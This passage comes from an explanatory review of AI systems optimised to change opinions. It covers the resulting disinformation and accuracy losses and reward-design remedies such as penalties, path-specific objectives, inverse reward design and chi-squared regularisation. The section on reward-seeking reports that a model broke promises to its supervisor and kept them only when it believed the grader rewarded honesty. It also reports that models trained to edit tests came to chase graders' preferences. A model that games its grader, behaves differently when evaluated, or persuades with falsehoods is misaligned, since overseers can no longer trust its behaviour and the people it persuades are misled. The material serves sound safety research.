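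The 22.3% rise is from 5.70% to 6.97%, or about 13 more flagged statements in every 1,000. If each rate comes from one statement per test candidate, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.1 percentage points, so the rise could plausibly be due to chance. Stronger evidence is that populism and disinformation both rose in both models under both kinds of training, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. However, these comparisons are not fully independent, because the two trained versions of each model share an untrained baseline.

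Populist rhetoric can increase without an increase in false statements. In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". A city that wanted its residents to be less hostile to each other would consider that change harmful, but the training signal included only the voters' choices and comments.

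El and Zou ran the same procedure on social media posts about news articles. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 6.64% and 5.53% respectively, although simulated users still preferred the trained model's posts. So training on an audience's approval does not always make a model less truthful. The two models' disinformation rates also ended up closer together than they began. The audience may have favoured a particular style of post, but two models are too few to tell.

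El and Zou tested whether real people share the simulated audience's preferences only in a sales task. Human raters compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. El and Zou ran no such test for elections, where party loyalty could make people respond quite differently from simulated personas.

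The main results also do not include a model trained for equally long on randomly chosen statements, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra disinformation comes from the voters' preferences and how much simply from more training.

### Training for persuasion and its effect on accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of real people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a chosen position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

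To optimise for persuasion, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model that predicted how much a conversation would change someone's opinion. Its training data were 56,283 earlier conversations. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This optimised only the choice among drafts and did not change the chatbot itself.

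In two open-weight Llama models, selecting outputs by a reward model's predicted opinion change raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The prediction was therefore a reasonable proxy for the change that people reported, and the result shows no sign that the selection exploited errors in the reward model. However, the share of accurate claims, which the reward model was not designed to predict, fell by 2.22 percentage points.

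The researchers also fine-tuned the same Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points, while persuasion rose by only 0.26, too little to distinguish from chance. Training on persuasive material therefore does not automatically produce falsehoods. Accuracy fell with the method that did make the models more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, which is good agreement for an automated judge. A difference of two points would be hard to notice in any single conversation.

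The number of claims helps explain why persuasion and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Selection by the reward model added an average of 1.15 checkable claims per conversation with the Llama models. Across prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. When prompted to argue with facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

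False claims may be a by-product of this large amount of information rather than the reason it persuades. In a separate test, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but persuasion did not improve. The estimate was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found no evidence that inaccurate claims persuaded better after accounting for the total number of claims. If false claims are only a by-product, a designer could discourage them without losing much persuasion, although the researchers did not train a model that way.

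In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) found that a chatbot using personal details and invented statistics moved people towards its side in 51% of debates, while short texts written by humans did so in 32%. The study had only 33 participants. The two conditions also differed in personalisation and in whether people could argue back, so the comparison cannot show what the invented statistics contributed.

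Selecting replies worked less well with commercial models. Averaged across two of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it added 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. By comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed how its training of the two versions differed, so the gap can't be attributed to training for persuasion.

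To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers combined the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. The estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. These conversations contained about 22.5 claims each, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

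In the first experiment, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinion remained after a month. A planner who measured opinion right after the conversation would therefore overestimate the lasting effect by a factor of about two and a half.

The setting also favoured the chatbots. Participants were paid and talked about politics for an average of nine minutes. Outside a study, many people would probably not start such a conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that chatbots persuade about as well per person as video advertisements, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to them limits their use.

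More recent systems may be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI can beat the experts. This makes the choice of reward matter more, but the finding is about how persuasive AI can be, not how optimising for persuasion affects accuracy.

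### When a model learns what its grader rewards

In the experiments above, a system could score well without any internal representation of how its score was produced. A language model trained for long enough may develop such a representation. If a city trained such a model to write posts and scored it with a stance classifier, the model might learn to predict which posts the classifier would count as successes, and write those even when they persuaded nobody.

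*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in coding tasks. The "grader" is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves users behaves identically to one that seeks the grader's approval, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described the preferences but never showed an AI acting on them. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader rewards, its beliefs about the grader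 are guiding its behaviour.

To measure how strongly they do so, let R₁ be the share of outputs with a given feature when the grader supposedly wants it and the other party does not, and R₂ the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The measure uses odds instead of percentages so that it stays informative when a feature is already very common or very rare.

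An earlier version of the test failed because it described only one party's preference for a certain style, and models inferred that the others probably shared it. Putting the two parties in open conflict ruled out that explanation.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. In some versions of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders wanted honesty, and in others these preferences were swapped.

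| Snapshot | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was shown any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. The model would therefore have looked trustworthy in a test that it believed rewarded honesty.

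A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The late snapshot also sided more with the grader on matters of style, where neither choice was better, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against company leaders, showed much smaller changes, which makes it less likely that later snapshots had simply become more responsive to any invented document. But on two of the four main evaluations, the increase was smaller and partly uncertain.

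The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so learning to edit tests seems to have made these models more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

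The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, and the tasks were mostly short. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check. The finding is a reason for caution about using policies built from language models in opinion networks. A policy like *PACIFIER*, which only ranks people for moderation, has no comparable beliefs about its grader, though it can still exploit whatever its reward leaves out.

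## Changing what the reward counts

If a reward leaves out something that matters, the designer can add it. For example, a city that cares about both the vote on its bus lane and the hostility around it can write a reward that depends on both. The city must then decide how to weigh one against the other, and the policy may still harm whatever the new reward leaves out.

### Adding terms and setting limits

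The simplest version subtracts a penalty:

reward = share of supporters − λ × polarisation

where λ is a weight the designer chooses. For the ten residents, plan A scores higher than plan C at any positive λ, because both bring the share to 70% but plan C raises polarisation. Once λ passes about 1.3, plan B overtakes plan A and the policy stops trying to win the vote.

Under a penalty, the policy will still cause harm if the votes it gains outweigh the penalty. Suppose plan C is the only campaign available. It scores higher than doing nothing unless λ is above about 5.3, so with a λ of 1 the policy would run plan C, gaining three votes and driving three firm opponents to the extreme.

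A hard limit rules out that exchange. The designer can maximise the share while keeping polarisation at or below its starting level of 0.50, and plan C then fails however many votes it wins. But because the limit applies to an average, the policy could still harm some people. It could push the firm opponents to −1.0 and stay within the limit by moving the four supporters from +0.8 to +0.7. Reducing polarisation below the limit also earns no extra reward.

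*PolicySim* multiplies its terms together. One of its aims is to get users with opposing views to interact without becoming abusive. When the recommender shows one simulated user's post to another, it receives

r = (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) × h × max(0, 1 − 4τ)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two users' stances from −1 to +1, h depends on how the second user reacts (with a reply or a like, for example), and τ is the toxicity of the reaction from 0 to 1. For a supporter at +0.8 and an opponent at −0.9, the first factor is 0.85. If h is 1 and the toxicity is 0.05, the reward is 0.68. At a toxicity of 0.25 it is zero, however far apart the two users are.

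When the reward is a product of several factors, a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on another. However, a zero is not a penalty, so a reply with a toxicity of 0.9 earns the same as one with 0.25, or as an exchange between two people who already agree.

The experiment simulated a discussion of anti-abortion legislation, where a positive stance meant support for it. The table includes two standard bandit algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, for comparison.

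| Policy | Interactions across stances | Toxicity | Mean stance | Standard deviation of stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.47 |
| ε-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.184 | 0.42 |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.34 |
| *PolicySim* | 56% | 0.039 | 0.376 | 0.48 |

The policy did well on both things its reward counted. But the mean stance also moved by 0.36, nearly a fifth of the scale, towards supporting the legislation. The formula does not favour that side, because the reward would be the same if every stance changed sign. More contact between the camps does not require such a shift either, since UCB reached 50% with almost no change in the mean, although toxicity rose.

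It is hard to tell how regular this side effect is, because the table has no margins of error and the users were language models reacting to news about the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. In another five runs, the mean stance ended at 0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost exactly neutral. The results therefore show that the reward does not control the average opinion, but they do not show that it pushes opinion in a particular direction.

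The text of *PolicySim* also says the spread of stances fell, but its table shows a rise from 0.47 to 0.48. The formula does not reward the policy for narrowing the spread. An exchange between users at +1 and −1 yields twice the reward of one between users at +0.5 and −0.5, so the policy's later rewards would shrink if contact brought people closer together.

Terms can also pull against each other. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *H-NeiFi*, trained a policy to bring simulated users to a single chosen opinion by hiding some of their contacts. The reward for each user at each step is

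r = (d₁ − d₁′) / d₁ + (d₂ − d₂′) / d₂

where d₁ is the distance from the user's opinion to the average opinion of the experts they follow, d₂ is the distance to the chosen opinion, and a prime marks the distance after the step. (Close to either target, a variant of the formula rewards staying there.) The first term is there to keep groups together. In this model people listen only to those with similar opinions, so if users in the middle move to the target too quickly, the users behind them lose their only link to it.

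If a user at 2 has experts at 1 and a target of 3, moving to 2.5 earns +0.5 for approaching the target and −0.5 for moving away from the experts. The total is zero, the same as for staying at 2. Guo and colleagues weight the two terms equally and do not test other weights.

With 80 users, opinions from 0 to 8 and no direct influence from experts, their method brought everyone into one cluster in about 22 steps. Two of the three comparison methods left three clusters. These figures average the ten best of 100 runs, so they don't measure how the method usually performs.

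Neither term accounts for how the policy gets its results. Guo and colleagues call their method non-invasive partly because users rarely notice when a contact temporarily disappears, but this also makes it manipulation by the standard of the International AI Safety Report.

### Penalising the change a policy causes

A designer cannot list every effect on people's views that might be harmful, but can instead penalise all change beyond what would have happened anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* using "safe shifts", changes in preferences that the designer trusts not to be especially harmful.

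In their model, a user's preferences at step t are a list of numbers uₜ, and so is the item the user picks, xₜ. The item's value to the user is the product uₜ · xₜ. The distance between the preferences that a policy produces and the safe ones is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

D is the value of the items people choose under the policy, judged by the preferences they have developed by then, minus the value of the same items under the safe preferences. If a fan of local news has come to love conspiracy videos, the videos have a high value under the new preferences and a low value under the old ones, so D is large.

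Carroll and colleagues try two versions of the safe preferences. One is the preferences users started with. The other is the preferences they would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random, which approximates having no recommender. The penalised policy maximises the equally weighted sum of the items' value under users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and their preferences under the random recommender.

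They tested this on simulated users who become easier to please once their preferences move to certain regions, so a recommender can increase its reward by pushing them there.

| Chosen items valued by | Short-term policy, no penalty | Long-term policy, no penalty | Long-term policy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
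| Preferences under the random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term policy got the most engagement, but from items that users would have considered worthless when they first joined. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised the value measured by users' initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21.

The penalised policy was trained on the same three numbers, so the improvement shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. To test whether a designer could calculate the penalty without seeing anyone's preferences, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of the users on records of past recommendations and choices. A penalised policy trained with that model scored a total of 15.52 on the simulated users themselves, compared with 16.05 for one trained directly on those users.

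However, the model underestimated the damage done by a policy without the penalty, estimating its value by initial preferences at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It ranked the policies correctly, which is enough to choose between them, but a designer who used its estimates to enforce a hard limit could approve a harmful policy. The method also has to assume a rule for how people choose among items, given their preferences.

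For the bus lane, the equivalent reward would be

reward = share of supporters − λ × average change in opinion caused by the policy

where the change is the absolute difference between each resident's opinion under the policy and under some baseline. One possible baseline is the residents' initial opinions. Another is the platform's ordinary feed. Suppose the ordinary feed would have hardened the three firm opponents from −0.9 to −1.0 and left everyone else alone.

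| Plan | Share of supporters | Average change from initial opinions | Average change from the ordinary feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| B | 40% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| C | 70% | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Plan A beats plan C when the penalty is measured from initial opinions, because plan A's penalty is smaller. Measuring from the outcome under the ordinary feed instead makes plan C win, because plan A is then penalised for keeping the opponents from hardening.

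The choice of baseline therefore determines which harms the reward does not penalise. If a platform uses its own feed as the baseline, the reward ignores any harm that feed already does. A random feed is not neutral either, because it reflects what people happen to post. If most posts about the bus lane are angry, most of the feed will be too. An earlier policy may already have shaped residents' initial opinions, and using those opinions as the baseline penalises changes of mind even when residents have good reasons for them. A city has good reason not to let whoever runs the campaign choose the baseline.

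Plan B has the largest penalty under both baselines, although it is the only plan that makes the opponents less hostile. A penalty on change therefore favours small shifts near the threshold.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either leads to influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. Judging a policy by the preferences people would have developed without it can still favour harmful influence, because those preferences may themselves be harmful. Forbidding all influence on preferences is stricter, but in most of their examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

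They also propose a test for influence that is clearly welcome. Let θ stand for any set of preferences a person could come to hold. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected return judged by θ. A resident who opposes the bus lane would probably object to being converted, even if the supporter they became would be glad of it, so most campaigns to raise the share would fail. Showing residents accurate figures on costs and journey times might pass, because they could welcome the figures whichever side they ended up on.

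### Ignoring effects that pass through opinions

A policy with a penalty for changing people can still gain from doing so if the extra reward exceeds the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove that gain instead. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs are one of their examples.

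Suppose the city rewards a policy for the number of bus trips. The policy could show timetables to people who already want to take the bus, or it could work on people's opinions of the bus lane. To remove the incentive for the second approach, the designer calculates the reward as if opinions had developed the way they would have under some default action:

reward for action a = U(a, Z₀)

where U is the return and Z₀ is the set of opinions that the default action would have led to. Timetables still raise the reward because they affect trips directly. Persuasion does not, because Z₀ is the same whatever the policy does.

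Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent going to get an ice cream. The long path is worth 1 because the ice cream melts. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. With the ordinary reward, the agent pushes the person in. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short one. The agent can still benefit from a change in the person's position, but it has no reason to cause one.

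Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations had some effect. The method is therefore safe only if unintended changes are harmless, a condition the researchers call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already cope with many competing influences. But if the articles that interest someone most also happen to radicalise them, a recommender could do harm without any incentive to change beliefs.

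The designer also needs to know Z₀. When an effect takes more than one step, experiments alone cannot separate the part that passes through opinions from the rest. The designer can separate the two in a simulator, but doing so on a real platform requires further assumptions.

If changing opinion is itself the goal, treating opinions as delicate leaves the policy nothing to learn. The reward is then the share of supporters there would be under the default action, which is the same whatever the policy does.

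The method can still help if the designer treats something else as delicate. The city could treat platform membership this way, so that the policy earns nothing by driving opponents away. It could also count changes of opinion that come by one route and ignore those that come by another. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, for example, the designer could compute expressed opinions from the new innate opinions but the old tie weights. In the two-person network, the policy would then earn nothing for strengthening the tie, but it would get full credit for bringing both innate opinions halfway to neutral, which would cut polarisation from 0.11 to 0.03.

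Outside a simulator, this would require estimating people's private opinions and deciding which ways of changing a mind are acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what counts as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

### Rewarding only the next step

A simpler way to discourage manipulation is to set the discount factor to zero. A policy that gets credit only for the immediate effect of each action is not rewarded for spending one step making people easier to win over in the next. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive hidden because changing people would still raise later scores, but the learner behaves as if it would not.

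The incentive does not always stay hidden. In one test, an action called "cooperate" reduces the current reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the next. A learner that cares only about the present should avoid it, and learners trained with a basic algorithm did. But when the researchers trained many such learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best, the learners often cooperated. Those that had cooperated earlier tended to score higher, so the selection process copied them. Q-learning, another common algorithm, failed the test in three of five runs even without this selection.

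In a simulated news recommender, this kind of selection made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried swapping the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the recommender experiment, the swaps slowed the drift in users' interests at first but increased it later.

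A city could recreate the problem by accident. If it ran several campaign policies and each month kept the one with the highest share, it would be selecting for long-term effects even if each policy had learned only from immediate rewards.

Some harmful influence also raises the reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of clickbait, which raises clicks now but lowers trust later. A policy with a one-step horizon always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. But a longer horizon rewards other kinds of influence. In another of the paper's examples, a user named Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 the first time, but this turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. Showing him conspiracy theories gives a negative total reward over one step and a positive one over three or more.

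When the goal is to change opinion, a one-step horizon keeps the main incentive, because the policy is still rewarded for everyone it converts in the next step, but it removes the policy's ability to plan. One post might move a resident from −0.1 to +0.1, but not from −0.9, so the policy would work on doubtful residents and ignore firm opponents. A short horizon therefore tends to produce quick, shallow conversions when the reward is an opinion share.

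### Treating the written reward as evidence

The remedies so far require the designer to know roughly what could go wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead assume that the designer has missed something. They treat the written reward as evidence about the true goal, but only for the situations the designer had in mind.

Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well, by the standard of the true goal, in the environment they are designing for. As a formula,

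P(written reward | true goal w) ∝ exp(β w · φ)

Here φ lists the features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, such as the number of supporters won. The weights w are the importance of each feature under the true goal, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal, given the written reward. If two goals differ only in the weight they place on something that never occurs in training, the written reward provides no evidence for one over the other.

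Suppose nobody could leave the platform in the training simulator, and the city defined the reward as the increase in supporters' share of active users. After deployment, the policy learns that certain posts make the three firm opponents quit. Plan A alone raises the share from 40% to 70%, a gain of 0.30. Plan A combined with removing the opponents raises it to 100%, a gain of 0.60, so a policy that maximises the reward as written will do both.

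Inverse reward design also allows for goals that put some weight on the fraction of people removed, which is 0.30 here. Suppose this weight could be −2, 0 or +2, with all three equally likely at first. Training involved no removals, so they remain equally likely.

| Weight on the fraction removed | Plan A | Plan A with removal |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| +2 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
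| Average | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Uncertainty alone does not protect the opponents, because the average still favours removing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore choose the plan with the best worst case,

best plan = argmax over plans of (min over w of w · φ(plan))

which here is plan A.

The plan this rule selects depends on where the scale's zero is set. In the table, removing nobody counts as zero. If the designer instead set the zero at removing three people, removing nobody would count as −0.30. The best plan under each possible goal would stay the same, but plan A's worst case would fall to −0.30 while the removal plan would score 0.60 under every goal, so the policy would choose removal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out this problem and compare several reference points. In their tests, the best reference point was the typical behaviour from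 training, which for the city would mean that nobody leaves.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on a simulated robot whose designer had considered dirt, grass and a target, but not lava. On new maps with 5% lava, a robot that took the reward literally was more likely to drive into the lava than one that used inverse reward design. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always matched in training but gave different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. The robot using inverse reward design went to the real target, where both sensors matched. Like those sensors in training, the share among active users and the share among all residents are identical until someone leaves.

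The robot did much worse when its reward depended on a classifier that recognised only the three familiar kinds of terrain, because the classifier could label lava as the target. A city would have the same problem if it gave its policy the share of supporters without the total number of people, because removing a non-supporter would then look like converting one.

Protection also depends on which goals the designer considers possible. If the most negative weight on removal were −0.5, the removal plan would have a worst case of 0.45 and would beat plan A. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible goals need not take the same form as the written reward, so a designer can include a weight on removal even if the written reward has none. But the designer still has to think of including that weight, or some feature that changes when people leave.

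The same caution also leads a policy to avoid good outcomes that are unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Similarly, a campaign policy that found a way to bring residents together for a well-informed discussion would avoid using it if nothing like that discussion had happened in training.

The method also does not correct mistakes about situations the designer did foresee. If the simulator had allowed removals and the written reward had led the policy to remove people, inverse reward design would treat the removals as evidence that the designer approved of them. Likewise, if the city rewarded the share of supporters when it wanted less hostility, and the policy learned plan A in training, the method would assign a higher probability to goals that favour plan A.

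## Limiting and correcting the optimisation of an imperfect reward

Rewriting a reward protects only what the designer thought to include. The designer can instead keep an imperfect proxy, such as the share of supporters, and limit how far the policy may stray from familiar behaviour to raise it. The designer can also let the policy find a bad way of raising the proxy and correct the reward at that point.

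### A proxy that holds under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal in the behaviour they have in mind. In one of their examples, a program controls some of the cars on a simulated motorway, and the true goal is short journeys. With ordinary drivers, journeys are shorter when the average speed is higher, so speed looks like a sensible proxy. But a policy trained on speed stopped a car on the slip road. The motorway traffic sped up because nobody was merging, while the cars behind the stopped one waited indefinitely.

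To make this precise, they start from a base policy, meaning a trusted or ordinary policy such as human driving or a city's usual campaigns. A proxy reward R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if

r = E[(R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ] > 0

where the average runs over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, m̃ and m are the two mean rewards there, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations. The definition places no condition on situations that the base policy never reaches. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true return than the base policy. This test is easier to pass than unhackability, which hardly any proxy satisfies. A policy can fall far short of the best possible result and still pass, as long as it beats the base policy.

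Suppose the city usually campaigns with leaflets, street stalls or public meetings, each a third of the time. One campaign in a hundred turns nasty, and opponents leave the platform.

| Plan | Probability under the base policy | Gain in share | Gain on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets | 0.33 | 5 | 4 |
| Street stalls | 0.33 | 10 | 9 |
| Public meetings | 0.33 | 15 | 12 |
| Driving opponents away | 0.01 | 17 | −5 |

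The gain in share and the gain on the true goal have a correlation of 0.84, so a designer who studied past campaigns would consider the share a good proxy. On average, the base policy gains 10.07 in share and 8.20 on the true goal. But a policy that maximises the share always drives opponents away, and its result on the true goal is −5.

### Charging for distance from the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a designer can prevent this by penalising distance from the base policy. Let J and J̃ be the true and proxy returns of a new policy, and J₀ and J̃₀ those of the base policy. If the new policy only visits situations that the base policy sometimes visits, then

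(J − J₀)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(J̃ − J̃₀)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies spend their time. The left side is the true improvement, which the designer can't see. The right side depends only on the proxy, the distance and r, so the designer can maximise that instead. This amounts to maximising

J̃ − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

The weight λ falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1, because a perfect proxy needs no restraint.

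The divergence is the sum of μ(x)²/μ₀(x) over all situations x, minus 1, where μ(x) is the fraction of time that the new policy spends in situation x and μ₀(x) is the same fraction for the base policy. A situation includes the action taken in it, and discounting makes later steps count for less. If the new policy always chooses a single plan that the base policy chooses with probability p, the divergence is 1/p − 1. In the example, σ̃ is 4.12 and λ is 2.23.

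| Policy | √χ² | Share gain minus √χ² | Share gain minus 2.23√χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 10.07 | 10.07 |
| Leaflets | 1.42 | 3.58 | 1.82 |
| Street stalls | 1.42 | 8.58 | 6.82 |
| Public meetings | 1.42 | 13.58 | 11.82 |
| Driving opponents away | 9.95 | 7.05 | −5.18 |

Subtracting the distance is enough on its own to rank public meetings first. The weight of 2.23 also guarantees that always holding meetings beats the base policy by at least 1.79 on the true goal. The actual improvement is 3.80.

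The penalty does not rule out the bad plan, though. If the policy may choose at random, the best penalised policy holds meetings in about 96% of campaigns and drives opponents away in the other 4%, four times as often as the base policy does. It still averages 11.3 on the true goal, well above 8.20. A city that finds any campaign that drives opponents away unacceptable needs a ban as well as a penalty.

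### Why situations, and why chi-squared

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback commonly use a similar penalty, but it compares the actions that the two policies choose, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. When each run consists of a single decision, as in the example, comparing actions gives the same result as comparing situations. The results differ when small differences in actions accumulate over several decisions.

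Suppose the base policy has a 0.1% chance each day of showing a firm opponent something that makes them leave for good, and a new policy has a 1% chance. The two policies act alike on almost any day, but after 100 days the opponent has left with probability 10% under the base policy and 63% under the new one. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that similar actions can lead to very different outcomes in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

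They also prove that this weakness is general. For any correlation below 1 and a broad family of distances between actions, there is an environment in which a policy improves its penalised score but does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

Chi-squared is instead the better measure because it grows faster than the KL divergence as a situation becomes rarer under the base policy. In the example, the KL divergence for driving opponents away is 4.6. If the base policy did this a hundred times less often, the KL divergence would only double, to 9.2, but √χ² would rise tenfold, to about 100. A KL penalty therefore needs a larger weight to deter very unusual behaviour, and that larger weight also discourages harmless changes.

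Counting visits to every situation is impossible in a large problem, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to distinguish situations the new policy visits from those the base policy visits. They use its output to estimate the ratio μ(x)/μ₀(x) and reduce the reward in each situation in proportion to that ratio.

### What the penalty achieved

The method was tested on five tasks where optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking. Each figure is the median true return over five runs with the best penalty weight for that method, so higher is better.

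| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

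Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the base policy on every task. They closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. A KL penalty on situations, ignoring actions, did better than chi-squared in the pandemic task, reaching −10.24.

These results somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the weights, which a designer could not do. Performance depends heavily on the weight. In the traffic task, cutting the best weight to a quarter of its value led to reward hacking again, with a return of −54.35. In the diabetes task, the heaviest weight they tried gave a return of −113.3, well below that of the base policy. In theory, too heavy a penalty should only make a policy overcautious, so the likely cause is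 an error in training or in the estimated distance.

There may be no suitable weight. In the bus-lane example, the weight must be above 0.23 for meetings to beat driving opponents away, and below 3.46 for them to beat the base policy. But suppose the best plan is a citizens' assembly, which gains 16 in share and 20 on the true goal. The base policy holds one in only 1 of 200 campaigns, so its √χ² distance from the base policy is 14.1. Driving opponents away gains more share at a smaller distance, so no positive weight can rank the assembly above it.

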